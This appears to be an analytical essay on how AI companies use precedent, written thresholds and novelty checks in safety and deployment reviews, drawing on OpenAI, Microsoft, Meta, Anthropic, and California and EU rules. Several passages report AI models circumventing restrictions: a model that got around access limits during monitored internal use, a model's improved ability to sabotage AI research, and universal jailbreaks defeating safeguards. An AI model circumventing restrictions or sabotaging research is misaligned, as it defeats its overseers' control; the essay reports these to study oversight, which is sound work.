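Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Some auditors may therefore start work before they know which standards to check.

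It is unclear whether they will see the files of past decisions. If their task is to "monitor model safety", in the White House's phrase, they could examine test results and safeguards for new models without ever seeing a file on a customer's use of a cloned voice. Such deployment reviews concern what a customer does with a model, and a fraudster can still impersonate an actor with a model that passes every safety test.

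An auditor with access to the records could, with fairly little work, test how reviewers treat precedent. The auditor could pick, say, 20 pairs of similar requests that received different answers and count how often the later reviewers had either explained why the earlier decision didn't apply or overruled it.

The auditors' independence is also in doubt. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance services and might gain from stricter rules about who can do this work, but the question is fair because the companies will hire the auditors themselves.

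### The five requirements compared

Google and Microsoft do best on the requirements that a company can meet by keeping good records. They have disclosed much less about the weight a past decision carries and what a reviewer must do to depart from it, the two requirements that would limit a reviewer's freedom. Both companies may have unpublished internal rules on these points.

| Requirement | Google | Microsoft |
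|---|---|---|
| Recorded facts | Case studies for reviewers, a few of them public | Written assessments for each project, and a few public case studies |
| Recorded reasons | Clear for credit scoring, vague for facial recognition | Three public reasons for the police refusal, with no ranking |
| A way to find it | Internal website and a shared list of harms; search by issue unclear | Internal tool that logs projects; search by issue unclear |
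| Some weight in later cases | Reviewers "apply precedents", with no stated force | Reviewers consider precedent, with no stated force |
| A rule for departing | No general rule described; the credit pause lasts until risks fall | No general rule described; the police ban lasts until a national law |

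## Whether written thresholds settle cases without precedent

Reviewers would need precedent less if a company could write rules clear enough to apply without consulting old decisions. Moore and Donnelly wanted ethics committees to work from such rules, and safety frameworks are the nearest thing AI companies have. Nearly all the evidence on how these frameworks work comes from the documents AI companies publish around each release.

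### From test results to a release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a release decision takes five steps.

1. Staff test the model for particular dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks.
2. They compare the results with two thresholds, High and Critical.
3. The threshold determines what the company must do. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, the same condition applies during development, whether or not the company plans a release.
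4. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members are OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, recommends safeguards.
5. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow roughly the same order. In 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and its Launch Review forum approves releases.

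OpenAI's written record is much fuller than anything Google or Microsoft has published about customer deals. OpenAI issues a long system card with each major model, describing the tests, results and safeguards. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) also includes a public summary of an internal report on safeguards, without the details that might help attackers. The card gives the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion but not its discussion, so readers can't tell whether anyone disagreed.

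### Deciding that a model is High

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant" security flaws. No test directly measures whether a target or a flaw fits those descriptions.

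OpenAI's staff therefore had to interpret them. They looked at past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. They then matched a test to each skill. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published three months earlier, contains this analysis word for word, so by February the company was relying on an earlier interpretation of its threshold.

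Passing all three tests was necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. Each earlier model had failed at least one, and the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership had reviewed those results with other evidence before deciding that the models fell short. The previous coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough. It scored 87% on the test that OpenAI linked to consistency, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, which the company called comparable. The gap was wider in simulated attacks on a network, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight.

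Outside evidence was mixed. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not solve any challenge in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking did as well or better in three other categories, though Irregular ran the two models with different software. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a High level of ability and treated the model as High.

A default like this is one argument for fixed rules, because if doubt is enough to trigger the safeguards, reviewers don't have to resolve it and have less need of earlier cases. But they still have to decide what counts as doubt, and the tests keep changing. The simulated network had two scenarios before August 2025, then five, then 15 by the following February. A reviewer who reads only that an earlier model "passed" or "failed" could easily misjudge the result.

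### One condition or two

The framework called for safeguards on internal use as well as on release, because a model that is good at hacking might be able to sabotage research or copy itself out of its developer's control. In the system card, OpenAI said it had recently realised that the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any High model needed these safeguards. The company said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods.

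The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the framework the first way. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group alleged OpenAI had released the model without the required protections against deception, sabotage and hidden abilities. The group also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

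OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the text. A spokesperson said the model had completed the full testing and governance process and had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests. The spokesperson added that "internal expert judgments", including the Safety Advisory Group's, had confirmed this.

The argument had legal stakes because California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Penalties could run into millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the law's demands low, since a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed. But the law does make the plan's wording matter to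 people outside the company.

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, it leaves much to judgement, because on that reading the written threshold for hacking triggered internal safeguards only if experts also found that the model was capable of long-range autonomy. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it listed long-range autonomy as a research category, meaning a possible source of severe harm that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. In February 2026 the company acknowledged that it had no robust tests or threshold for this ability and was relying on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of computer tasks.

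If the Midas Project was right about the text, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it had met the requirement anyway. The company had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use.

### A reading that later system cards followed

The February note works as an interpretive precedent. It settled what a general text meant while deciding one case. That gave later reviewers a reason to read the text the same way, and they appear to have done so.

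| Model | Finding on autonomy | Consequence for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | No evidence of long-range autonomy | Framework did not require safeguards, on OpenAI's reading |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | No evidence of long-range autonomy | Same reasoning, almost word for word |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | No evidence of long-range autonomy | Same reasoning, in shorter form |
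| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Able to act autonomously | Framework required safeguards |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the requirement to Astra's cyber capabilities together with its "ability to act autonomously". These are the same two conditions as in February, but this time applying them was inconvenient for the company. Astra is still an imperfect test of whether OpenAI holds to its reading when doing so is inconvenient, because the model had also reached the Critical level, which calls for safeguards during development anyway. A model that was autonomous but only High would be a clearer test.

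The cards also refer to one another, unlike Microsoft's published case studies. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI points readers to the GPT-5.3-Codex card for its analysis of how attackers might use a model. It also cites the earlier model's limited coherence and trouble sustaining goals in internal use as evidence that a model with a similar profile would probably have the same limits.

That inference is sensible for one step, but over several it could become the pattern Vaughan found at NASA, with each model cleared partly because the last one caused no trouble. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI again cited limits observed in internal use, while reporting that the new model seemed slightly more misaligned than its predecessors in most categories. It found no evidence of high-severity misalignment in any of those categories.

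The way OpenAI introduced its reading is also open to question. Adding "and long-range autonomy" to a published rule narrows it, much as the hotel's panel would have narrowed the bank's precedent, unless the condition was always part of the rule. OpenAI says it was, and outsiders can compare that claim with the rule's wording, but only the company's own records could show what it intended in 2025.

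### A rating that OpenAI reversed

OpenAI handled another change more openly. In August 2025 it treated GPT-5 as High for biology without definitive evidence, "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for stronger models. It withdrew that rating in March 2026, in an appendix on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

OpenAI's main reason was a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from several companies, including GPT-5 from partway through the trial. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with AI models completed the work, against 6.6% of those without. OpenAI took this as compelling evidence that GPT-5 did not give novices the meaningful help that defines its High threshold.

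OpenAI then decided the new case by comparing it with the old one. GPT-5.4 mini scored lower than GPT-5 on three of four biology tests. With its refusals counted as correct answers, a deliberately cautious assumption, it scored higher on three of the four, but mostly by small margins. OpenAI judged the two models closely comparable and concluded that neither was High. It kept the High rating for its later, more capable models.

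This is probably the clearest example of overruling that any AI company has published. OpenAI named the decision it was abandoning, explained what had changed and said how far the change extended. It would pass the test the Supreme Court set for agencies in *FCC v. Fox*.

This decision is harder to reconcile with the cybersecurity decision six weeks earlier. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The laboratory trial did not rule out a meaningful effect either. A pooled estimate put novices' success with AI at about 1.4 times their success without it, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced novices' success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. In this case, however, OpenAI asked whether the whole body of evidence supported a High rating, which is a different burden of proof.

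The two cases can be distinguished. The biology decision rested on evidence from people working in a laboratory, while the cybersecurity decision rested mainly on benchmarks, and the framework gives more weight to direct evidence of real-world help. But OpenAI did not discuss this difference in the appendix. A reviewer required to follow the February decision or explain departing from it would have had to address it.

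### How good the safeguards must be

Once a model crosses a threshold, someone has to decide whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Most of what that phrase means comes from OpenAI's published decisions.

Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.3-Codex, which are techniques that reliably defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. They found six that worked completely. Britain's AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours, and it succeeded on roughly 78% of test requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still found the safeguards sufficient. The company reasoned that such attacks were hard to discover, that monitoring could catch users who succeeded, and that it could fix publicly reported weaknesses quickly.

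The institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not check the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The Safety Advisory Group again found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI reported that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from a separate round of outside testing.

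Both decisions may have been right, since hours of expert effort are a crude measure and the models and safeguards differed. But a product team preparing the next model could cite both approvals as evidence that a universal jailbreak doesn't have to block release. To contest that argument, reviewers would need to know which other protections the group had relied on each time, and how heavily.

### Pausing and resuming

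Written thresholds give more guidance on when to stop than on when to start again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) disclosed that the company had paused internal access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, the model had got around restrictions on what it could reach, in ways that existing tests had not covered.

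OpenAI built new tests from these failures, trained the model to keep track of its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. Staff then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and staff judged all the actions the safeguards missed to be of low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

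Critics objected that OpenAI had published no standard for resuming. The account doesn't include what share of misaligned actions the monitor had to catch, or who decided that the missed ones were minor. The replay was also an uncertain test, because the model did not necessarily attempt the same thing twice. For models at the Critical level, the framework required the company to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but did not define that standard.

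OpenAI defends itself by arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company has to start with limited access, watch closely and be ready to stop. That is a fair reason not to expect a complete standard in advance, but it also supports using precedent, since reviewers without a complete rule need to know what earlier reviewers accepted. The tests built from past failures already partly serve this purpose, because they check a later model in the situations where an earlier one failed.

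A second pause followed within weeks, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff then reviewed each workload individually to decide whether it could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

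The account of the second pause does not mention the replay test that had justified ending the first pause. But OpenAI did turn the August decisions into general requirements for isolation and monitoring, much as Google turned its refusals on credit scoring into a policy. Workloads that did not meet the requirements stayed paused.

One of the new rules shows how written criteria can guide decisions without precedent. When the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Because the rule sets a time limit and a default action, two teams could apply it to the same alert with little room for disagreement.

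Another rule uses an earlier model as its precedent. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model "of Sol capability or higher", referring to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July. Anyone applying the rule has to compare the new model with Sol, and will need a record of what Sol could do.

In mid-August, OpenAI still had the largest planned training run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", and it did not say how much evidence would be enough.

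### When tests cannot rule a danger out

Anthropic had faced the same difficulty in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. With earlier models, its tests had clearly ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards aimed mainly at people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With Opus 4, they no longer could. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it decided to act as though it had and applied the safeguards.

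OpenAI reasoned similarly about Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that preliminary tests and expert assessments had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. By the release on 3 September, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra met the threshold. Waiting for proof would have delayed the stricter controls by almost four weeks.

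When reviewers are unsure, adding extra safeguards works well if they are not too burdensome. This approach helps less when reviewers must judge broadly whether the risk from a model's misalignment is low, which requires weighing several kinds of evidence. They might rely on signs that the model is well aligned, or on its inability to do serious damage.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex before its release and found it better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models. According to OpenAI, Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to cause harm.

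The recorded reason for judging a model low-risk would matter when reviewing the next model. Good alignment training might offer some reassurance about a more capable model trained the same way, but if the risk was low only because the model's ability was limited, that reassurance disappears as soon as the ability grows. A later reviewer who found only "risk low" on file could wrongly apply the decision to a more capable model that it did not cover.

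### Correction or retreat

Companies write their own frameworks and can change them. OpenAI has several times changed its framework, or announced that it would, close to a major release. In April 2025, the month it released its o3 model, it removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address that risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In February 2026, in the document that announced GPT-5.3-Codex, it published its interpretation of the internal safeguards. On 18 August, 16 days before releasing Astra, it said it would revise the framework again.

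The August announcement looks least like a retreat. OpenAI had already slowed its training and accepted monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It said the framework needed to cover training as well as deployment and to reflect what future models could do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the company as saying that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face incident. But neither of OpenAI's August posts set a standard that the safeguards for a Critical model had to meet before release.

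The February clarification is the most doubtful of these changes because it removed a possible obstacle to a model OpenAI was releasing that day, and nobody outside the company could object first. OpenAI was open about the clarification, as a company should be when it finds an unclear sentence in its own rules. Six months later, it was still planning the revision that might make the meaning explicit.

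Companies learn most about the gaps in their rules when they apply them to a real model, so the timing of a change alone can't show whether it is an honest correction or a convenient one. A company could remove much of the suspicion by judging the pending release under the stricter reading and applying the new wording from the next model onwards. If that would be unreasonable, it could publish the change and its reasons some weeks before the release, and state what the old wording would have required.

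California's law makes such a procedure more important. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has a section on how the company updates the document and approves changes. OpenAI (2026) said the document explains how its practices fit emerging legal requirements, including those of California and the European Union, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. A regulator trying to enforce either framework will need the version in force on the day of each release and any interpretation OpenAI was applying at the time.

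## How reviewers recognise that a case is new

A reviewer who finds "risk low" in the file on an earlier model has to decide whether that finding covers the model under review. The reviewer can miss a novelty by treating a new case as familiar, or raise a false alarm by treating a familiar one as new.

Suppose an update to the bank's voice clone lets it detect when a caller is upset and soften its tone to keep them on the line. The customer, the actor and the callers haven't changed, so the product team gives the same answers on the intake form, and a single reviewer approves the update based on the bank's precedent. This is a missed novelty, because no panel has asked whether software should exploit a caller's mood. It would be a false alarm to send the hotel chain's booking line to a full panel only because the company has never had a hotel customer. The panel would spend an afternoon on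 questions that the bank's panel had already settled, and it might settle them differently.

A new fact makes a case new only if it is relevant to the reasons for the earlier decision, so the clone's sensitivity to mood matters and the hotel does not. A case can also become new because a known risk has grown, as the risk of fraud did once cloning a voice required ten seconds of recording instead of an hour.

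Product teams are poor judges of novelty in their own work, because they tend to say that nothing has changed if the last similar request succeeded and to point out many differences if it failed. They also have little reason to complain about a lenient decision, so a company that adjusts how it sorts new cases from familiar ones in response to complaints will probably miss more new cases over time.

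### How ethics committees handled new technologies

Genetic research suggests that reviewers can be slow to agree on how to handle something new. In *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit*, Sara Huston recalled that in the 2010s ethics committees disagreed about which genetic results researchers should give to participants and which risks they should explain. Some committees were "overly lenient" and others "overly protective". Huston, a geneticist, eventually joined one to supply the missing expertise. She said committees slowly became fairly consistent in handling genetic data by sharing information at conferences and by word of mouth. An AI company can't wait that long, because its product will be obsolete before its reviewers agree.

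Thomas Harter, who chairs the ethics committee at Emplify Health-Gundersen, thought that most inconsistencies probably arise when people review studies whose science they don't understand. Such reviewers may not know enough to notice that anything is unfamiliar. A panel that knows privacy law but not speech software could easily mistake mood detection for a minor improvement in sound quality.

Another committee did recognise a new case. Researchers wanted to put cameras on cribs to study sudden infant death. Members asked whether AI could identify people in the recordings, whether courts could use the footage in child abuse cases, and whether visiting nannies had to consent. The committee deferred the study until legal and privacy experts could advise. A company's panel could likewise list the questions a request raises and check whether the old file contains the answers.

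These are recollections from interviews, not measurements. They do fit the experiment with the feeding trial, in which opt-out consent divided the committees.

### Microsoft's trigger lists

According to Microsoft, staff must report a project for a Sensitive Use review if the project's foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Examples include software that decides who gets healthcare first and cameras in public spaces that could restrict people's right to assemble.

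These criteria measure how much is at stake, not whether the case is new. A hospital system will meet them even if it is the hundredth one reviewed, while a toy unlike anything reviewed before may not. The Confidentiality Advisory Group's exclusions also reflect the stakes rather than novelty. It makes sense to look hardest where a mistake would do the most damage, but someone still has to work out which of the serious cases are new.

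Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how the company identified new cases under an earlier committee structure. An employee, often a seller, reported the case. A local "Responsible AI Champ" then gathered the facts and searched past cases for guidance on a similar scenario. If there was none, or the case needed more expertise, the champion took it to a working group. The most novel and consequential cases could go up to senior leadership. The champion was therefore the first to judge whether a case was new. Microsoft now has champions throughout its product groups, so they know the technology well but may be close to the teams that want to launch.

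How an employee describes a request affects what reviewers notice. When a law enforcement agency wanted facial recognition for traffic stops, prison check-in and prisoners' movements, a Microsoft employee submitted these as three use cases. The working group rejected the first and supported a trial version for the other two. If the employee had filed a single request for "identity checks", a reviewer could have approved all three because the safest was acceptable. Microsoft also wanted the agency to come back before using the system in any other way, so the approval specified what would count as a new case.

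Microsoft says Copilot Cowork qualified for review because of its "agentic capabilities", but none of the three published criteria mentions agents. Reviewers may have reasoned that an agent with access to someone's email could cause one of the listed harms, or they may use a longer list internally.

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also defines restricted and unsupported uses. The Office of Responsible AI places specific limits on restricted uses and updates those limits periodically. Unsupported uses are foreseeable uses that the team did not design or test for, or that it advises customers to avoid. A record of unsupported uses should be especially helpful to later reviewers, because it shows what the earlier assessment did not cover. If the bank's file recorded that nobody had tested the clone on distressed callers, a reviewer would see at once that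 the mood feature was new.

All such lists lag behind the technology. In 2025 Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI started an Emerging Technologies programme to examine new capabilities, such as memory and agents that operate a computer, before formal policy covers them. Because the programme is responsible for looking for novelty, the company doesn't have to rely on product teams to report it.

In its Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft (2024) told teams to update a system's impact assessment at least once a year, whenever they added an intended use, and before each new stage of release. Microsoft has since rewritten the standard, but the yearly check is worth copying because it can catch cases where the world has changed around an unchanged product, for instance because telephone fraud has become common.

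### Meta's automated sorting

Microsoft also uses a questionnaire to sort its generative AI releases. Staff answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the relevant requirements. Factual questions are a sensible choice because staff have less room to pick a convenient answer to "Does the system remember earlier conversations?" than to "Is this product novel?"

Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, risk assessors had to approve a product update before it could reach billions of users. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" that listed the risks and how to address them. The team would confirm before launch that it had met the requirements. People would still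 review some projects, including those with new risks, but product teams would decide when to request human review.

This means that the people who decide whether a case is new have the strongest reason to say it isn't. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

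Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. The documents, however, showed that Meta was considering automation in areas such as AI safety, risks to young people, and violent content. Both accounts could be true, since most changes in a sensitive area may be routine, such as a new button in a teenager's settings menu. But that defence works only if the system reliably identifies the exceptions.

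In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk and privacy teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. In an internal memo, Michel Protti, the chief privacy and compliance officer for product, attributed the cuts to the move from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more automated process. People Matters reported that a spokesperson confirmed the cuts and that Protti again reserved "novel and complex issues" for human judgement.

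Protti (2026) wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI was doing a first pass in most cases by March 2026. Experts double-checked its accuracy and focused on the most novel and consequential problems. It isn't clear whether they checked every case or only a sample. Protti described the new process as faster and more accurate but gave no error rates.

The software also fills in parts of the intake documents, which saves time but could hide what is new about a product. If it drafts answers from the forms of similar products, the new form will resemble the earlier ones, and the system that reads it will have nothing unusual to detect.

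Meta's *Privacy progress update* describes a more definite test for some cases. In effect, a case is new if none of the company's existing requirements fits it. Meta reviews about 1,800 products, features and data practices a month against hundreds of reusable requirements, such as deleting a user's data within a set time when asked. When the requirements may not cover a new product, as with some AI features, senior experts decide, and Meta turns their decisions into further requirements.

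That test catches a product that matches nothing on record. It works less well when a product meets every familiar requirement but also does something new. The mood-sensing clone might delete recordings on time, carry the right notice and never ask for a password, even though nobody had considered how it would affect upset callers. EPIC, a privacy group, made the related objection that assessing risk requires understanding the context in which people will use a product and whom it will affect.

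### When the law lets an earlier assessment stand

Regulators face the same problem, because a developer can't repeat every safety test after every small change. *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. For companies with annual revenue above $500 million, the report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to publish a new report for smaller modifications.

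The law does not define how much change is substantial. Large developers must instead explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. The advantage is that engineers who understand the model write the test, and Anthropic has argued for "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can adapt as practice improves. The drawback is that the company writes the test and applies it.

The law limits that freedom by holding a company to its published framework. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The ban on misleading statements about compliance exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company would therefore take a legal risk by quietly stretching its own definition, but might not by writing a loose one at the start.

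The European Union relies more on comparison with a particular model. The safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (drafting led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers lighter duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, the large, medium and small versions of Claude, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it does most of the work for Opus.

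A developer does not have to publish summaries of its framework and model report for a model that qualifies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that the developer can also skip independent outside evaluation if it demonstrates the similarity, partly through comparable benchmark scores.

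The reasoning resembles the result model of precedent, since a smaller model with the same safeguards and fewer dangerous abilities seems to have at least as strong a case for approval on every point. But a small model's safeguards may be easier to bypass with prompts, or the model may be cheap enough for a fraudster to run a thousand copies, so reviewers need to compare more than benchmark scores.

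An ethics committee in the United States can similarly rely on a central committee's approval of a large trial. Relying on another group's assessment is safer when reviewers still read it. Harter said some local committees might assume that a centrally approved study must be ethical, but his own had occasionally hesitated because members weren't sure the study could answer its research question.

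### Ten small steps

The choice of comparison also determines whether reviewers notice gradual change. Suppose a company sends a release to full review only if it is more than 25% more capable than the version it is compared with. Each of ten releases is 10% more capable than the one before. Compared with its predecessor, every release passes as familiar. But the gains multiply:

capability after ten releases = 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the starting point

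No release since the original has had a full review, and the tenth is more than two and a half times as capable as the original. The company could instead compare each release with the last version that had a full review.

| Release | Gain over previous release | Gain over last fully reviewed version | Capability relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 10% | 21% | 1.21 |
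| 3 | 10% | 33% (full review) | 1.33 |
| 6 | 10% | 33% (full review) | 1.77 |
| 9 | 10% | 33% (full review) | 2.36 |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 2.59 |

The fixed reference produces three full reviews in ten releases, which is not a heavy burden. The panel for the ninth release should also look at the last column. If it considers only the 33% gain since the sixth, it can drift as before, but in larger steps.

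Microsoft reviewed its image generator MAI-Image-2 partly by comparing it with its predecessor, MAI-Image-1. For the first model, staff tested the bare model, added filters, tested again with internal and public prompts, and then tightened the settings on pictures of children. MAI-Image-2 started with the same safeguards. After examining more than 2,000 of its images, among other tests, Microsoft judged its risk low and "consistent with Image-1". That comparison was reasonable from one model to the next, particularly since Microsoft had reviewed the original thoroughly. But the published account says that a "very small number" of images were potentially harmful, and a reviewer of a third model would need the actual number to tell whether the risk was gradually rising.

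Under California's law, a model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The total always starts with the original training run and includes all later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a developer can't stay under the limit by splitting the work into small updates. The test for substantial modification doesn't automatically give the same protection, because each company writes that test itself and could choose to compare every update only with the previous one.

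The EU's approach also depends on the reference model, which must already have been shown to comply with the code. If that means the reference model must have had a full assessment of its own, the approach works like the third column of the table. If a second model could rely on the first one's assessment, and a third on the second's, successive models would drift further from the one that was fully assessed.

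Comparing each release with a fixed reference version can miss important changes. If a voice clone learns to speak a language the actor never spoke, a single capability score may rise by only 10%, but the new ability could matter more than all the earlier gains together. Reviewers therefore need to ask what a release can do that the reference version could not, as well as how much better it is.

### Who can challenge the decision

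All four methods leave the first judgement mostly with the organisation that wants to release the product.

| Method | Who makes the first call | When | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's triggers | The employee who reports the case, then a champion or specialist | Before release | Other staff, if necessary as whistleblowers |
| Meta's automated review | The product team and the software | During development and before launch | Meta's own experts and auditors |
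| California's law | The developer, using its published test | At or before release | State authorities |
| EU code | The developer, which must demonstrate the similarity | Before it relies on the earlier assessment | The EU's AI Office |

The people who will receive the calls or appear in the pictures have no formal role in any of these. In California, outsiders can at least read a company's test and complain, as the Midas Project did about the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. EU signatories must keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, so a regulator could re-examine a claim of similarity long after release.

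The dispute at Meta was partly about whether ordinary product changes needed human review. A former executive told Allyn and Bond that "less rigorous scrutiny" would create higher risks, and a current employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible". Both spoke anonymously, the executive for fear of retaliation. Whether or not either was right, a company will miss some useful objections if its staff will dispute a classification only in secret. Katie Harbath, who worked on policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable, saying automation could cut duplicated effort as long as people kept a check on it.

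Ethics committees let members openly question what kind of case they are reviewing. Huston described a study that was close to approval when she objected that it looked less like research than a way for the institution to make money by expanding its standard treatment. The earlier discussion had evidently not settled what kind of case it was, and after her objection the committee opposed the study.

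Harter's committee had the opposite problem, because the applicant's question seemed too familiar. Surgeons wanted to test whether a drug given during an operation reduced shoulder pain afterwards, and reviewers found that earlier studies had already answered this. The lead researcher asked to explain in writing how the trial differed, and the committee postponed its vote. A company could copy both practices by letting any panel member challenge a claim that a case is familiar, and by requiring a team that claims its case is different to state the difference.

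### What too much caution costs

Companies could avoid missing new cases by sending every case to a full panel, but few have the time. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and Protti wrote that experts often used to spend hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start. Harter's committee invites researchers to its meetings to correct misunderstandings, which he admitted slows things down and which larger committees would struggle to do.

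Published figures on the cost of a full review are scarce, so this example of the trade-off is invented. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests a month, 20 of them new, and can choose between two sorting rules.

| | Relaxed rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| New cases sent to full review | 18 | 19 |
| New cases missed | 2 | 1 |
| Familiar cases sent to full review | 98 | 294 |
| Total full reviews | 116 | 313 |

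The cautious rule catches one more new case and causes 196 more unnecessary reviews. It is worth adopting only if missing a new case does more harm than 196 unnecessary reviews. That is probably true for a model that might help someone build a weapon, but probably not for a hotel's booking line. A company should therefore be quicker to suspect that a case is new when the stakes are high, which is a good reason to combine a list of triggers like Microsoft's with a questionnaire.

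False alarms also make reviewers less attentive. About one full review in six concerns something new under the relaxed rule, but only about one in 16 does under the cautious rule, and a panel that has just reviewed 15 familiar cases may not examine the next one closely.

A short human check would ease the trade-off. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 313 requests that the cautious rule picks out, and sent only those that seemed new to full review, the checks would take about 52 hours a month. That is much less time than 313 full reviews would take, although the reviewer would sometimes be wrong too.

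Audits of the kind Meta described can find missed cases afterwards, but only slowly. The relaxed rule lets 884 requests through without a full review, including the two new ones. If auditors picked 100 of those requests at random, they would have about a 21% chance of picking at least one of the new ones. Repeating the audit every month for a year would raise that chance to about 94%, but customers might have been using the product for months by then. Auditors would probably do better to concentrate on products that had changed a lot since their last full review.
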